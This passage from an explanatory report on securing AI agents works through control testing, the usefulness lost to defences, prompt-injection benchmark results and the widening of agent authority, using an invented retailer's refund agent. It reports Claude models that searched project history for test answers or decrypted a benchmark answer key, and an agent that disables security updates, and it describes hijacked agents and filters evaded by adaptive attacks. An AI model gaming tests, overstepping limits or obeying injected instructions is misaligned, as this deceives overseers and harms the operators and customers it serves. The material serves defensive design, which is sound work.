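| $200 to a stranger's card | On | The harness blocks it |
| $200 to a stranger's card | Off | The payment system blocks it |
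| $900 to the card that paid | On | The harness blocks it |
| $900 to the card that paid | Off | The payment system pays it |

Only the harness could stop a hostile model from issuing an oversized refund to the right card, although the retailer appeared to have three layers protecting its refunds. The payment system enforced only the card rule and the daily limit of $2,000. The retailer could fix this by adding the $500 ceiling to the payment system, under an account that the harness can't use.

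Testing a classifier takes many trials because it misses only some attacks. The retailer could send the same 1,000 test attacks through each of three classifiers separately and compare which attacks got through. If each classifier missed 100 and the misses were independent, all three would miss about one attack in common. If they had about 20 misses in common, that would suggest a β of about 0.2. Each classifier's own miss rate would be 10% in both cases, so those rates alone would not show the difference.

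An alarm should pass its test only if someone receives it and stops the agent. The retailer could trigger alarms without warning the on-call staff, including at weekends, and measure how long they take to stop the agent.

These tests are also risky because they deliberately remove safeguards, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym. The retailer should run them in a separate copy of the system with invented customers, no working payment key and no network route to the live system. Monitoring and the means of stopping the test should stay on unless they are the controls being tested. For most of this work, a fixed script is safer than a capable model because it won't look for another way out when a control blocks it.

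## What the controls cost in usefulness

An agent that did nothing would pass all of these tests. Controls that limit harm also interfere with legitimate work, so a designer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for that protection.

Least privilege makes some of this conflict unavoidable. It requires somebody to list an agent's permitted steps in advance, but people use agents for their ability to choose steps that nobody listed. That freedom also helps attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with attacks that adapt to the defence, groups tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. The model is old and the groups were small, but the pattern is plausible, because a hostile request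 in a letter looks like part of the task when the user has told the agent to do whatever the letter asks.

### What the costs consist of

A false denial occurs when a control blocks a legitimate action. At the invented retailer, a customer writes from a new email address that matches no record, so a member of staff has to help her instead of the agent. Even a low rate of false denials adds up over a long task. Claude Code's auto mode blocked about 0.4% of benign actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, if blocks are independent, the chance of at least one false denial is 1.6% in a task of four actions and 55% in a task of 200.

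Some controls make a whole task impossible. One of Ji and colleagues' standard policies for SEAgent blocks an outgoing email if highly sensitive personal data has led to it. If the retailer labelled its customer records that way, the support agent could look up an order but could never email the customer about it.

The delay that controls add is often minor. With its memory component on, SEAgent raised the average time for a one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds, which someone waiting for an email would not notice. But a reply that needs human approval at 11 pm may wait until the morning shift.

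Controls also take up users' time, mostly through requests for approval. Good design can keep these requests rare. In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, only 6% of policy updates added permissions and so needed the user's approval.

The least visible burden is maintaining the policies. To run SEAgent on AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues had a model label 74 tools and people correct the labels. In another test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks because Wikipedia was labelled "unfiltered". The agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the false denials, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a hostile edit could then lead to a sensitive action. An organisation has to make a judgement like this for every tool it adopts, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public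 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How AgentDojo measures usefulness and security

Most researchers who test these defences use the simulated tasks and planted instructions of *AgentDojo* (2024), which defines three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
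- **Targeted attack success** is the share of pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a test combines ten tasks with five attacks, making 50 pairs. The agent completes the user's task safely in 40 pairs and carries out the attack in two, so utility under attack is 80% and attack success is 4%. In the other eight pairs, the agent neither carries out the attack nor completes the task, and the attack success rate doesn't show these unfinished tasks. An agent that stopped whenever it read something suspicious could score 0% on attack success, but anyone could stop it from working by sending it a suspicious message.

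The table gives results for several defences. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent (2025) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | – | About the same | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent (2025) | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | – | The same or slightly fewer | 6.8% | 0.5% |
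| SEAgent | API-Bank for tasks, AgentDojo for attacks | 73.0% | 68.3% | 39.1% | 0% |
| PIGuard, a filter for injected text (2026 test) | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 89.5% | 54.4% | Under 10% | 0%, or 8.2% with adaptive attacks |
| *aiAuthZ* with a strict allowlist (2026) | AgentDojo banking, two 2026 models | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| *Bounded Agents* (2026) | AgentDojo banking and office, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 58.8% and 86.7%, under attack | – | 0% |
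| Progent, in the same 2026 test | AgentDojo banking and office, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 59.7% and 88.5%, under attack | – | 0% |

The last two rows compare two defences with each other, not with an unprotected agent, so they don't show how much either defence reduces usefulness. Shi and colleagues give no figure for CaMeL, saying only that it "affects utility" and requires changes inside the agent.

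### What the results support

The 2025 results are dated because newer models resist the same attacks much better without help. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, but on an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the *aiAuthZ* test, no attack succeeded against either of the two 2026 models even when they were unprotected, so the defence couldn't improve the attack score. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which accounted for the whole fall in usefulness from 100% to 80%. Because the 20-point fall comes from a single payment, it is a very rough estimate of how much usefulness the defence removes.

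Current models still appear to need these controls. AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, whereas real attackers adapt. The filter in the *AutoDojo* test stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter. *Bounded Agents* cites a Gray Swan test in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. AgentDojo counts an attack only if the attacker's goal is met, so a score of zero can also hide attempts that failed for reasons other than the model's resistance. The *aiAuthZ* gateway blocked seven calls that attackers had induced.

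The loss of usefulness seems to depend heavily on how precisely a control separates good actions from bad ones. The filter reduced task completion by 35 percentage points. Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that removed whole tools before the agent started. With this defence, the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent and more attacks succeeded, because the defence had to either remove a tool the task needed or leave it fully available to the attacker. The retailer has a similar choice between removing the refund tool and limiting each refund to $50.

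Precise rules have limits too. *Bounded Agents* simulated a fully compromised model, and in 14 of the remaining failures (78%) the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. Blocking that type of action would have blocked the task.

SEAgent's average hides large differences between tasks. On tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, but on tasks that needed three or more, it rose from 66.7% to 77.8%. It isn't obvious why a defence would help with harder tasks, so some of this difference is probably chance. In a version of the test without SEAgent's memory component, the score for two-tool tasks fell only from 79.3% to 71.3%, which suggests some of the loss comes from the way SEAgent clears and restores the agent's context.

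Shi and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly by changing how Progent handled requests for extra permissions. Rejecting every request was the most secure automatic setting. Approving every request let slightly more attacks through, but the agent completed more tasks than under a fixed policy. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, though the researchers assumed that this person was security-conscious.

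Each AgentDojo test is a single task with a fixed set of tools, so the scores are little help in predicting false denials over hundreds of steps or permissions that build up over months. They also exclude the time people spend on approvals and policies. The benchmark assumes an honest user, whereas the support agent takes requests from strangers. The retailer would learn more by running its own old emails through a proposed policy, with payments disabled, and counting the legitimate refunds that the policy blocks.

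### How far to deploy

The six national cyber agencies take the most cautious position. In joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, they tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They argue that agents are hard to predict, may behave differently during tests, and still lack mature security tools and standards. Their example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

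Applied strictly, this advice would exclude even a support agent that only drafted replies, because it reads customer records. Agents would be left mostly with repetitive, well-defined work, where the ability to choose new steps is least valuable. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest considering other solutions, including dropping the task. The advice also restricts agents by category of task, regardless of how much damage they could still do with the controls in place.

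But an organisation can apply the agencies' rule before it knows how much damage its agent could do. Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's incident-response agent, for example, got another agent to write code. Starting with low-risk tasks seems right for a company deploying its first agent, but a permanent restriction to such tasks would probably give up too much usefulness.

Anthropic argues that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do work that once needed a person or a team, and that hard limits on the damage make wider use reasonable. It says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic sells these agents and doesn't quantify what is lost by holding back. An agent with that much access has a large blast radius, so the company must be relying on more than tight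 limits.

The more serious difficulty is that agents may be able to get around the limits. One Claude model searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and another identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic acknowledges that the improvements that make an agent more valuable also make it better at finding gaps in its limits. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only for operators who retest the limits they set with each new model.

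OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push users towards tools with fewer controls. At the retailer, a frustrated employee might paste customers' emails into a private chatbot, whose use the company could not restrict or log. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens. There is better evidence that people loosen the controls on a tool they already use. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had approved some shell commands in advance.

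This warning could be used to justify weakening almost any control, so the operator's response to the friction matters. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. That could reduce frustration without giving the agent more authority.

### Least autonomy

An agent with narrow permissions can still have a lot of influence if other agents act on its output. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege doesn't account for this because it is applied to each identity's permissions separately. Least autonomy also covers the authority that an agent gains when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. For example, an agent that approves other agents' access to data may have no access of its own.

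Parisel places every resource in a tree, with the whole company at the root and departments below it. The distance between two actions is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with their sensitivity. Suppose the retailer's email reader writes to a queue in the support department, and the refund agent reads that queue and the finance department's payment records. Only the whole company contains both departments, so D = 0. If F is 1.75 for the payment records, the distance is 0.875. Two resources within the support department have D = 1, so their distance is at most 0.25.

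The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if either the first can write something that the second reads or the two can exchange messages. The largest distance between the relevant actions must also reach a threshold that the company chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, the reader gets an arrow to the refund agent, so the reader's "effective autonomy" includes everything the refund agent can do. A reviewer would know to look closely at the queue.

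The formula could mislead the retailer about agents that interact only through a shared resource, because it compares what the first agent can write with what the second can read and ignores what the second can change. If the reader could write only to the queue, and the refund agent could read only the queue but could pay out money, the distance between them would be zero. The method would then draw no arrow between them at any threshold above zero, although this is the connection an attacker would want.

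Parisel presents the method as a design-stage complement to least privilege and says an arrow is not evidence that data actually flows. The method may help a company with many agents decide which connections to review first. It doesn't settle how much autonomy to allow, because the distance measures only exposure. A lower threshold marks more connections as risky, and the formula has no term for the useful work the retailer would lose by cutting them.

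### Three versions of the support agent

The retailer can compare usefulness and harm directly by putting both in dollars. Suppose a person takes four minutes to answer an email without the agent, and staff time costs $25 an hour (both numbers are invented). Answering 400 emails a day then takes 26 hours and 40 minutes. The retailer considers three versions:

- **Drafts only.** The agent writes replies and proposes refunds, and a person checks each one in a minute.
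- **Refunds to $50.** The agent sends most replies and issues small refunds itself. Staff spend 48 minutes a day on the 24 actions that need approval.
- **Full access.** The agent can open any record and refund up to $500, with no approvals and no daily limit.

The expected losses use the earlier estimates of about 1.5 hijacks a year and a loss per hijack of $750 with the $50 limit and a quick stop, or $240,000 with the $500 limit and an eight-hour delay.

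| | Drafts only | Refunds to $50 | Full access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff hours saved per day | 20.0 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| Value of that time per year | $182,500 | $236,000 | $243,000 |
| Expected loss per year | About $0 | $1,100 | $350,000 |
| Net benefit per year | $182,500 | $235,000 | −$107,000 |

Full access is a bad choice here even without counting leaked records. It saves only 48 more minutes a day than the $50 version, worth $7,300 a year. The retailer would come out ahead only if hijacks happened less than about once every 33 years.

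The choice between the first two versions is closer and depends on how quickly someone notices a hijack. The $50 version saves $53,500 a year more than drafts alone. The table is based on staff stopping a hijacked agent within 15 minutes, but a careful attacker could avoid triggering the alarm and take up to the $2,000 limit each day. If each hijack continued at that rate for more than about 18 days, the extra losses would exceed the extra savings, and drafts alone would be the better choice. At 67 days, the average for insider incidents, the expected loss would be about $196,000 a year.

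The retailer can reverse the ranking again by lowering the daily limit to $200, which cuts the expected loss after 67 undetected days to about $20,000 a year. The lower limit would also send more honest refunds to staff. If there were 14 more a day and each took two minutes, the staff time would cost about $4,300 a year. The $50 version would still be ahead by roughly $30,000.

The estimate of zero loss from hijacks in the drafts-only version is optimistic, because it assumes that a person who checks 400 drafts a day catches every bad one. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the retailer's staff did no better, the drafts-only version would also lose money to hijacks, and its advantage in the slow-attack case would shrink or disappear.

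### When to widen an agent's authority

Suppose the $50 version works well and the retailer wants to raise the limit to $100. OpenAI advises companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and to expand an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits are effective. The retailer could require the following before it raises the limit:

1. **The agent needs the authority regularly.** Parkinson and colleagues, in their proposal for elastic least privilege, would count how often an agent has borrowed a permission in recent tasks. If the share is high enough, the system asks the owner to consider making the permission permanent. They stress that frequent use is evidence of need but not of safety.
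2. **The agent has already made these decisions well.** It can recommend refunds between $50 and $100 while staff make the decisions. If 300 recommendations contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At ten a day, this takes a month.
3. **The controls work at the new limit.** A quiet month is weak evidence about attacks, since perhaps nobody tried a good one, so the retailer should stage some. OpenAI recommends response drills before broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.
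4. **The retailer can afford the worst case, including repeats.** Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. For refunds, the daily limit solves most of it. Raising the limit per refund to $100 barely changes the worst case if the daily total stays the same.
5. **The new authority expires unless someone renews it.** OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones, and calls for a new review when an agent gets new tools, data or autonomy.

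Parkinson and colleagues warn that small increases in an agent's authority can each look reasonable and still add up to far more than anyone would have approved at once. The retailer should compare each request with the agent's original permissions as well as its current ones. It should also take back authority that proves to be of little use. If only two refunds a month fall between $50 and $100, the higher limit saves staff four minutes a month, and the retailer should lower it again.
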